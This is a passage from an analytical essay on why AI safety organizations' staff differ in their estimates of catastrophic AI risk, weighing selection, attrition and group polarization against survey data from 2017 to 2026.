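OpenAI in 2024 looks more like Hirschman's 1970 account. The people who cared most about long-term risk left, the company closed the team several of them had worked on, and those who remained didn't protest on nearly the scale of the campaign for Altman. The fit is loose because the company's managers chose to close the team and some safety staff kept objecting. Korbak says he had been raising concerns about monitoring AI agents for months before OpenAI fired him.

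Anthropic in September 2026 is closer to the 1993 version, since Hubinger and Marks were answering a resignation. But voice had come first, when more than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Hubinger had also published his doubts about alignment before Coxon left, so the resignation let him repeat them to a much larger audience. East Germany lost people by the thousand, and the regime could not survive if they were free to go, whereas Anthropic can replace most of the people who resign.

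An AI company can't easily replace its best-known researchers, and this may give staff some influence over it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that criticism works partly because companies fear that employees will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He wants more staff to object internally and sometimes to resign in public. Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and Zarkesh gives it a great deal of credit for both steps. These changes fit Wiblin's argument, but the summer's incidents and pressure from governments could also explain them.

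Public resignations can also go too far for Wiblin's purpose. If Hubinger and Marks had resigned as Coxon did, their warnings might have reached as many people, but Anthropic would have had two fewer senior researchers in the meetings where it decides what to train next.

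## How optimists and pessimists sort into different organizations

When a safety researcher leaves one organization for another, the field's average p(doom) stays the same, but the two organizations' averages may change. If people tend to join colleagues who share their estimates, each organization becomes more uniform than the field, and its staff's estimates become less representative of the field's.

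### Schneider's model

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this kind of sorting in his 1987 attraction-selection-attrition model. People apply to organizations that appeal to them, organizations hire applicants who resemble their staff, and employees who don't fit leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe this as a cycle, since the people who stay determine what the place is like for the next applicants. As Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) explain in *Do People Make the Place?*, Schneider expected organizations whose staff are alike to respond badly to new threats, stagnate and eventually fail.

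Evaporative cooling corresponds only to the attrition stage of Schneider's model. In that model, an organization can become uniform even if nobody resigns. For example, a graduate with a p(doom) of 80% might apply to MIRI because she agrees with what it publishes, while a classmate at 5% might never consider applying.

Suppose nine researchers work in three organizations of three. In each organization, one person puts p(doom) at 5%, one at 25% and one at 60%, so each organization averages 30%, as does the field. Then people change jobs until everyone works only with people who share their estimate. The field's average is still 30%, because nobody has joined, left or changed their mind. But the organizations now average 5%, 25% and 60%, and colleagues no longer disagree about p(doom).

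For organizations of equal size, the spread of estimates across the field splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within organizations} + \text{variance of the organizations' averages}$$

The moves leave the total variance here at about 517 squared percentage points but shift all of it from within organizations to between them.

Before the moves, a survey of any one organization would have given the right average for the field. Afterwards it would give 5%, 25% or 60%, depending on the organization, and all three are wrong. Surveying all three organizations fixes this only if their staff reply at similar rates. If all three people at the 60% organization reply but only one person from each of the others does, the average of the replies is 42%.

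### How well the model has held up

The best-known test, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), used personality scores from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. The organizations' average scores differed by more than chance would explain, even after the team controlled for industry.

That result is weaker support than it sounds. It shows that the second part of the variance is above zero, and with 13,000 people even a small difference between averages would make the test come out positive. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, point out that such a test can come out positive even when the people inside each organization vary widely. Data from a single date also can't show that organizations become more uniform over time.

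Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, studied 87 store managers, all women, at one bookshop chain. If misfits leave, long-serving managers should resemble each other more than new ones do. The managers completed the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which scores people on four scales. On the scale that separates planners from people who keep their options open, the variance was 884 among managers with less than 18 months' service and 432 among those with more than five years. The variance fell by less on two other scales and rose on extraversion, from 499 to 808. With so few managers, chance could explain all of these differences.

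Other researchers have tried to isolate single stages. Bretz and colleagues showed students recruitment interviews for two invented firms, one that rewarded individuals and one that rewarded the group, and asked them to choose one to work for. The students who chose different firms differed on only one of 14 personality needs, the need for achievement, so attraction alone did little sorting. *Some Differences Make a Difference* (1991) reports that among the top management teams of 93 banking companies, studied over four years, the more varied teams lost members faster, as the attrition stage predicts.

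Oh and colleagues measured people at several points in time, which is a better design than measuring them once. Organizations became more uniform, to varying degrees, and hiring contributed most. Attraction contributed most to the differences between organizations. If the same holds in AI safety, hiring filters do more than resignations to make colleagues alike. But these studies measured personality, which changes slowly. Someone's p(doom) can change a lot in two years of working with the same people, so colleagues may agree because they influenced each other rather than because they were alike when they arrived.

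### Bensinger's 2021 survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI invited about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk to answer a short survey, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and the average answer was about 30%. When he asked about the same outcome resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, the average was about 40%. The answers ranged from 2% or lower to 98%.

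On the question about AI systems, the five MIRI researchers gave an average estimate of 80%, while respondents from OpenAI averaged 21%. The 22 people who named an organization other than MIRI averaged 28%, and the 17 who named none averaged about 45%. The MIRI and OpenAI groups are tiny, but surveying only MIRI would have produced an average almost four times as high as surveying only OpenAI.

MIRI's staff were less uniform than their average suggests. Their five estimates ranged from 66%, or odds of about two to one, to 98%, or odds of 49 to one. The standard deviation in log-odds was about 1.4, close to the 1.5 of the hypothetical starting pool in the earlier model of joining. The staff agreed that the risk was high but disagreed widely about how high, which fits the weakness in the 1998 test. Organizations can have very different averages even when the estimates within each one vary widely.

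The mix of organizations also affected the overall result of Bensinger's survey. Another survey from about the same time went to some of the same organizations and got 75 replies. It asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse, which should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's question about AI systems. But its average was 23% and its median 10%, compared with about 40% and 30% for Bensinger's question. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the other survey worked at MIRI. Without the five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey, its average would still have been about 35%, so they account for about 5 points of the 17-point gap between the averages.

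The question format may explain some of the rest. The other survey was multiple choice, with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers seem normal. His own survey let people type any number. But his respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and worried a lot about AI, and he suggested that some might have leaned towards his view. He saw their names, though he removed them before publishing the answers.

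People may also give lower risk estimates when their names are public. One reader had collected about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from people at the same organizations, and Bensinger's results ranked around fourth highest. Bensinger suspected that optimists publish more readily because people who call the risk "low but worrying" sound like sober scientists, while those who call it "probable" sound like cranks. Another reader had noticed that he gave lower estimates in conversation with people he thought a high number would put off. The main objection is that earlier anonymized surveys also produced low estimates, though they should have produced high ones if anonymity were what mattered.

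In 2017, with help from a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of a technical failure that permanently ruined the future above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who qualified (58%) did so on the closest question. He noted that researchers' views could have changed in the intervening four years. But someone who works at the most pessimistic organization in a sorted field could also easily overestimate how pessimistic the rest of the field is.

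### Conjecture and later surveys

Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, surveyed its staff in April 2023 (Conjecture, 2023). Twenty-three people replied, and 22 answered each question about risk. Their median estimate of the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, was 70%, and the mean was 59%. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median rose to 80% and the mean to 71%. Nobody answered below 10%.

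Respondents complained that the questions had no time limit. The survey covered staff from across the company's teams, including any who weren't researchers. Like MIRI's staff, they were far from unanimous. The mean was 11 points below the median, which implies that a minority gave much lower answers than the rest.

Conjecture's 71% describes one organization, so the difference between it and Bensinger's 40% two years earlier does not show that the field became far more worried. The gap between MIRI and OpenAI in 2021 was larger than that difference, among people who answered the same question in the same month.

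No safety organization seems to have published a similar survey of its staff in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent survey covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February, 59 of them estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. These figures combine people from many organizations and include only attendees who agreed to share their answers.

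### The founding of Anthropic

Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Outsiders often describe this as the staff who worried about AI risk leaving those who didn't.

*What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, complicates that story. It says Amodei led the push to train ever larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. According to the essay, Paul Christiano opposed this strategy internally, while Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported it. Christiano also left around that time and set up a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. If people had sorted themselves by their risk estimates, those who most wanted to slow down would have been the most likely to found a breakaway company, but Amodei had wanted to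 speed up.

Amodei explained the split to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 by saying that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. A founder has reasons to describe his departure politely, but this explanation fits Amodei's record at OpenAI better than a difference in p(doom) does.

Bensinger's survey is weak evidence the other way. He invited people who had recently left OpenAI, and the 17 respondents who named no employer gave estimates about twice as high as OpenAI's staff did. Anthropic's founders announced the company two days after the survey closed, so any who replied might well have left the employer box blank. However, nobody outside the survey knows how many of the 17 had ever worked at OpenAI.

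Trust also appears to explain most later transfers. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 after his dispute with OpenAI's leaders. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, but he said that OpenAI had supported such work, and he left Anthropic within six months. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026, and Jacob Coxon lost confidence in both companies. Press coverage can make such moves look closer together than they were. Shapshak (2026), in *AI safety warnings finally heard*, wrote that Mrinank Sharma had resigned on the same day as Coxon, but Sharma had left about seven months earlier.

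Trust and p(doom) are hard to separate, because someone who thinks the leading company is reckless has a reason to raise her estimate. Researchers could partly separate them by asking employees for both their p(doom) and their confidence in management, then tracking who moves to another company. If movers and stayers had given similar risk estimates but different ratings of management, trust would be the better explanation for the moves. Such moves would also leave both companies' average p(doom) roughly unchanged.

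### Irving's 50% and other individual estimates

Public statements are easier to find than staff surveys, so people often use them to compare institutions. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several other estimates, including those of Elon Musk and Amodei.

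| Person | Institution | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Elon Musk | xAI | up to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 25% | Things go really badly |
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | about 50% | Superhuman AI kills everyone |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | 99.5% | AI kills him |

The table has company staff at the top and a campaigner at the bottom, which could reflect sorting, but the estimates are hard to compare because they are for different outcomes. Hubinger gave only a lower bound for a single decade, so he and Amodei might agree about the risk.

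Irving also warned that he wasn't claiming precision. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language article based on a report in the British *Express*, quotes him explaining that several years ago he concluded the risk was between 10% and 90% and couldn't narrow it down. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. He doesn't expect to go below 10% or above 90% until humanity has either survived or not.

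Irving's range has the same midpoint in percentages and in log-odds, but someone torn equally between 1% and 50% would get about 25% by averaging the percentages and about 9% by averaging the log-odds. Two people with the same uncertainty can therefore publish very different numbers depending on how they turn it into a single figure, which may explain part of the gap between Irving and others in the table.

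It is also unclear which institution Irving's estimate should count for. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he joined Resolution, an alignment research organization. He explained his move into government in *Why I joined AISI*, arguing that coordination was important and short of people, though he still thought technical work was critically important. He seems to have moved to where he thought he would be most useful, and he is still uncertain about the risk.

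A few named examples can show that people with a certain view can work at an institution. Irving's career shows that someone can run safety teams at two leading AI companies and a government institute and come to put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. It doesn't show what his colleagues thought, because people who expect a catastrophe have more reason to write for *Time* than people who put the risk at 2%. Reporters sometimes present one employee's estimate as the institution's. Financial Express attributed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to Anthropic, although he had written "I personally think", as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

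Suppose an institute has 100 researchers whose risk estimates average 15%, and its chief scientist, whose estimate is 50%, leaves. The average falls by about a third of a percentage point. But if newspapers treat the chief scientist's estimate as the institute's view, and his successor says 5%, they will report that the institute has become ten times less worried.

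## Group polarization and selection as rival explanations of agreement

Colleagues who give similar estimates of AI risk may have agreed before they met, or they may have influenced each other since. Selection explains their agreement by who joined and who stayed, while group polarization explains it by the tendency of like-minded people who discuss a question to move further in the direction they already leaned.

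### Experiments on like-minded groups

Discussion can make a group bolder or more cautious, and the best predictor of which way it will move is its median opinion before anyone speaks. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) use this to reconcile the experiments they review in *Extremism and Social Learning*. In 1961 James Stoner found that people who were inclined to take risks became more so after discussing a decision together. Other researchers later found shifts toward caution. Taiwanese participants became more cautious on many questions where Americans had become bolder, and Americans became more cautious about whether to marry, or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain.

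Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the idea of group polarization in 1969, after asking 140 male secondary-school students to discuss Charles de Gaulle and Americans. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, the discussions left the students more strongly in favour of de Gaulle and more strongly against Americans. David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the research in 1976. According to a summary of their review by EBSCO, a research database company, only the group's average reliably shifts, so any one member may still move the other way.

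Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested group polarization on political issues with 63 citizens of Colorado. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and the members of each group ended up closer to one another. Polling the participants only afterwards would have shown two uniform groups far apart, which sorting also produces, although nobody had changed groups.

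Groups polarize on estimates as well as political preferences, and P(doom) is an estimate. Glaeser and Sunstein cite an experiment in which people discussed how far below sea level Sodom lay and came away with more extreme answers. They also report that juries often award punitive damages at least as high as the highest figure any juror favoured before discussion.

Discussion can also make people's views less extreme. The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberations in which people of different political views discuss evidence together. At one of them, support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, as Colorado Politics (2026) reports from Fishkin's book. Many of the Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, but learned that undocumented immigrants commit few crimes and do pay taxes. Fishkin's groups differed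 from the Colorado groups in both their membership and how much new information they got, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

### Why discussion moves people further

One explanation of group polarization is that people in like-minded groups mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose five colleagues lean towards a high p(doom). Each knows two arguments for high risk that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same argument for low risk. When they talk, each learns eight new arguments for high risk and none against it. Even if they all weighed these arguments perfectly, the group's average p(doom) would still rise.

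Social comparison is a different explanation, in which people adjust their views to maintain how they see themselves and appear to others. A researcher may think of herself as taking AI risk more seriously than most people do. If her colleagues all put the risk at 30%, her own estimate of 30% no longer sets her apart, so she gradually raises it to maintain that self-image.

Greater confidence may also be enough to polarize a group. People who are unsure of their opinion tend to stay near the middle, and hearing others agree makes them surer and therefore more extreme. In experiments, people's opinions have become more extreme simply because others corroborated them.

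The supply of arguments can't be the whole explanation, because groups polarize even when members hear only each other's conclusions. Social pressure can change what people say. In one older experiment that Glaeser and Sunstein describe, 19% of people answering alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who had heard four others agree. Some of the second group may have privately kept their earlier view, in which case a survey that recorded names would overstate how far their beliefs had moved.

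### Counting the same evidence twice

It can be rational for people to hold more extreme views after a conversation. Glaeser and Sunstein imagine three people estimating a quantity that they would put at 0 without any evidence. Each has a private clue, and the clues suggest 0, 1 and 2. Everyone gives the starting point four times as much weight as any one clue, so their estimates before talking are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they pool the clues, all three arrive at 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their earlier estimates. Each had stayed close to 0 because one clue is weak evidence, and three clues together justify moving further from it.

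This works only if the clues are independent. Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that it explains the Colorado results, because the participants had followed the same public debates for years and had little to tell each other. They think people are "Credulous Bayesians", who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability but treat what others say as fresh and unbiased information. Such people become more extreme and more confident but less accurate.

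An online essay, *A potential problem with group epistemics*, applies the point to forecasts of AGI. In its example, Alice studies whether AGI will arrive within 20 years and becomes more confident that it will. Bob then reads mostly the same sources, reaches a similar view, and becomes more confident still when he notices that Alice agrees. That last increase is a mistake, because Alice's opinion rests on evidence he has already used. The error grows with the number of people. If four people form their views in turn, and each treats every earlier opinion as independent, the fourth counts the first person's evidence four times.

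The mistake is easy to see in log-odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. Two researchers start at a p(doom) of 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds. Each then finds evidence worth +1.5, which raises their estimate to −1.44, or 19%. Their estimates after comparing notes should depend on how much of that evidence is the same.

| Their evidence | Correct estimate after talking | Estimate if each treats the other's view as new |
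|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 51% | 51% |
| Two thirds shared | 28% | 51% |
| Entirely shared | 19% | 51% |

In the bottom row they have read the same book, so the conversation should not change their estimates. If they instead move to 51%, and the next week each treats the other's new confidence as further evidence, they reach about 96%. Double counting can also push estimates down. Two engineers whose shared evidence is worth −1.5 should stay at 1.2%, but they fall to about 0.3% if they count that evidence twice.

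Real people can't be this naive, because ten colleagues who had all read the same book and each counted the other nine opinions in full would go from 5% to over 99.999%. But even slight naivety matters, since if each treated a colleague's opinion as only one-tenth new information, they would still end up at about 48% when the book justified 19%. Glaeser and Sunstein show that when people share a source of error and are credulous enough, adding members makes a group less accurate. AI safety researchers share much of their reading, so they are at risk of making this mistake.

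### Agreement on arrival

Selection and polarization predict different risk estimates among newcomers. If a safety institute's staff put the risk at 40% on average because of selection, new employees should already average about 40% on their first day. If polarization is responsible, new employees should start at, say, 25% and move up. Under ordinary conformity, they would arrive with a wide range of estimates and converge on their average without raising it.

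Comparing newcomers with veterans isn't enough to show whether people become more worried after joining, because veterans may worry more only as a result of the doubters among them quitting. Telling these explanations apart requires recording each person's answers on arrival and again later.

Selection and group polarization also work together. Discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leans, and selection is an obvious possible cause of that initial leaning. The second stage of evaporative cooling, in which the remaining believers encourage each other, is polarization that follows selection.

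It can also be unclear when somebody joined the field. A researcher who puts the risk at 40% when she starts her first safety job may have put it at 5% before she spent two years in a university discussion group. Her estimate would look like selection to her employer, but the group's organizers might have seen it rise through polarization.

### Friends who were already alike

In 1978 the sociologist Denise Kandel tried to separate selection from influence among teenagers. She had students name their best friends at two points in time and compared the pairs on marijuana use, minor delinquency, educational plans and politics. Some pairs became friends only after the first point, so friendship couldn't have caused any similarity they already had then. Growing similarity among pairs who stayed friends would point to influence.

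The textbook section *Homophily* (the tendency of similar people to associate) reports that Kandel found strong signs of selection. Friends who were alike in marijuana use, misbehaviour and educational plans tended to stay friends, while those who differed widely tended to split up. New pairs of best friends were more alike than the old pairs had been. Politics was a much weaker predictor of who became or stayed friends.

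That exception matters here because p(doom) is an opinion. Teenagers can be friends without discussing politics, but safety researchers presumably find it harder to avoid discussing whether AI will kill everyone. They may therefore sort themselves by p(doom) more than Kandel's teenagers sorted themselves by politics, though her study can't show this.

People also choose their associates only from those they meet. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed a large university community and found that very similar pairs were more likely than average to form ties, but that friends of friends and people who shared a setting were also much more likely to do so. A safety researcher who hires a friend's former colleague may end up with someone like-minded without looking for that.

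### Why watching people over time may not be enough

A single survey of a group can't show whether its members agreed before they met. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that even observing a network over time may not be enough to tell.

They start with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. The two might be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, and their love of thrills also leads them to jump. Or the bridge might be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

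The love of thrills is the difficult case because nobody has recorded it. Joey's jump is evidence that he loves thrills, and his friendship with Ian makes it more likely that Ian does too. Joey's jump therefore helps to predict Ian's later jump even if Joey has no influence on him. Knowing what Ian did in the past doesn't remove the problem. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and people's past behaviour still predicted what their friends did next.

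If two safety researchers share an office, and one raises her p(doom) in March and the other raises his in June, she may have persuaded him. But both may also give unusual weight to long theoretical arguments, which could be why they both wanted to work there, and he may have read the same alarming paper three months after she did, so the dates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest ways to separate influence from selection. Researchers can measure the trait that brings people together or the trait that moves their opinions. They can also use a comparison person, an approach that Shalizi and Thomas credit to Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis. If the second researcher's estimate tracks his office mate's much more closely than it tracks that of an equally similar former colleague he no longer speaks to, the excess is probably due to influence. Asking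 people for their estimates before they join also helps, but researchers who do so in panel studies still need to know why the same people might have changed anyway.

### Arguing about AI risk for months

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) come closer to an experiment on AI risk. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, discussed threats to humanity. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but by the end neither group had materially changed the other's views.

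The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no one will know for decades who was right. Someone who overestimates how many people agree with her may also take too much reassurance from that agreement.

FRI followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and people in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median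 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so disempowerment alone did not count. In log-odds, the gap between the two medians shrank by about 8%. If each side had given the other's opinion the same weight as its own, they would have met at about 1.8%.

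Even the 8% may overstate the effect of the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation for the small effect, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The groups held different views of how the world works. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Shalizi and Thomas warn about traits like these, which could influence both which colleagues people choose and how they react to news about AI.

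The result is typical of adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and about 41% said it was complicated.

### From eight weeks to several years

These projects are good evidence that argument between people who disagree has little effect, at least on those who have already made up their minds. They are much weaker evidence about polarization, which happens among people who agree. Both FRI projects deliberately mixed people who disagreed, and nobody in them spent months talking only to their own side.

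Rosenberg and colleagues did find a hint that people listen to their own side. For each group, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. That would be sensible, but it could also lead to double counting. If five peers change their minds because of one paper, someone who counts them as five pieces of evidence will overreact.

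The participants were also unusually unlikely to change their minds. FRI picked them because they disagreed strongly, and people recommended for their concern about AI have usually heard the main objections already. A student in her first month at a safety organization may be far easier to persuade than any of the 22. She also depends on her colleagues for references and friendship, whereas FRI's participants could return to their ordinary lives after two months.

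Time may matter most. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, less than one working week, whereas colleagues can spend years in the same office. If each weekly lunch with worried colleagues raised a newcomer's log-odds by 0.01, her p(doom) would rise from 5% to 5.4% after eight weeks, a change that no study of 22 people could detect. After 150 lunches, or about three years, it would be 19%.

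## How the field's risk estimates changed as newcomers arrived after 2022

If years among worried colleagues can raise a newcomer's p(doom), the number of newcomers matters. Most people now in the AI safety field joined after 2022, and nobody seems to have asked them for a risk estimate when they arrived. The evidence about them comes from a few small surveys of safety workers and four large surveys of machine-learning researchers, from whom the field recruits many of its technical staff.

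### How large the field became

In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on policy, forecasting and advocacy. By September 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, about 700 of the 1,100, or 64%, would have been newcomers. The field's average risk estimate therefore gives more weight to newcomers than to people who stayed.

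Both totals are rough because they add up estimated staff numbers at organizations found through web searches, which misses academics who do safety work without calling it that. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that his centre had about 18 full-time safety researchers, not the 10 on the list. The policy list probably overcounts. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, although one of them thought that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

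The 2022 count may also have been too low. Organizations that already existed in 2022 account for about 300 of the 2025 policy total, three times the 2022 estimate for all policy work. They may have grown very fast, but more likely the 2022 count missed many of their staff. If the field had 600 people in 2022, entrants would still make up at least 45% of the 2025 field.

### Who arrived

Governments added a group that hardly existed before. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation all opened in 2023 or later and together account for about 135 of the 1,100. The number of people who list AI governance as a research interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

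The 2025 count includes only about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Companies can enlarge that group quickly by transferring people, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it moved researchers from capabilities to safety. Transferred engineers skip most of the recruitment filters, so their average p(doom) may be close to that of engineers in general.

Machine-learning academics are the hardest to count. Some run university groups that appear on the list, and others split their time between alignment and ordinary research.

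### The 2017 baseline

In 2017, Bensinger predicted from private correspondence that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put the chance of a ruinous technical failure above 10%. This is the usual baseline for the early field, although it was not a measurement.

When Bensinger brought up the claim again in 2021, another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, offered to bet against it. Shah also doubted, less confidently, that it had been true in 2017. Bensinger's 2021 survey found 58%, but the 80% might have been wrong from the start. The difference is weak evidence that the field became less worried, because the 80% was a guess and the 58% came from a sample of 19 people.

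Other early figures were lower. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's report on his survey, mentioned a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 was 5%. But the conference covered all kinds of global risk, and few attendees can have worked mainly on AI.

One participant in the 2021 argument put outside analysts' risk estimates at about 3% and AI safety researchers' at about 30%, and attributed part of the gap to self-selection. Another questioned whether self-selection makes the higher figure less accurate. If some people notice real warning signs sooner, they will join early, and the early field will be more worried and better informed than the people who follow. On that view, newcomers who lowered the average estimate would make it less accurate.

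### Surveys of safety workers

Only a few surveys have asked safety workers for a number, and no two used the same question.

| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future far worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them want | 30% | 40% |
| Second survey of safety organizations, about the same time | 75 of 135 | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
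| Conjecture staff, April 2023 | 22 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control | 70% | 59% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Conjecture is a single company, so only the other three surveys come close to describing the field. The 2026 mean falls between the two 2021 means. No trend is visible, but changes in wording and in who answered could easily obscure a moderate one.

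Field's 2025 survey doesn't help, because it measured agreement with statements and included very few safety researchers.

*Big Picture AI Safety* fills part of the gap with interviews of 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how AI might go wrong and how likely a catastrophe was. Its writer chose them partly for seniority and variety of opinion, so their answers can't provide an average for the field, and some of the variety among them comes from the selection. Nobody from MIRI was available. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The writer concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than outsiders might infer, but there was no earlier set of interviews to show whether the division had grown. One interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, has since decided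 that alignment will happen by default.

The field's leaders still disagreed widely at the 2026 summit. Their risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. The organizers gave no response rate. One critic complained that the guest list favoured people close to effective altruism and a few of its office hubs, a cluster he thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A second critic named five other groups, including MIRI and the Pause AI campaigners, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of them were "decently" represented.

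The summit's question is also ambiguous. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Some of them may have counted a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment, but Bensinger's question was about AI systems and left that out. The biggest limitation here is that the summit was for leaders, most of whom had presumably joined the field before it grew.

### The pool: four surveys of machine-learning authors

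AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Most of the people surveyed work outside the safety field. The latest round went to 19,874 email addresses, so the 600 technical safety workers would have made up only about 3% of the list even if all of them had been included.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Median risk | Year of even odds for human-level AI |
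|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In 2016, respondents estimated the risk of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, with extinction as the example. In later rounds, respondents estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

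In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

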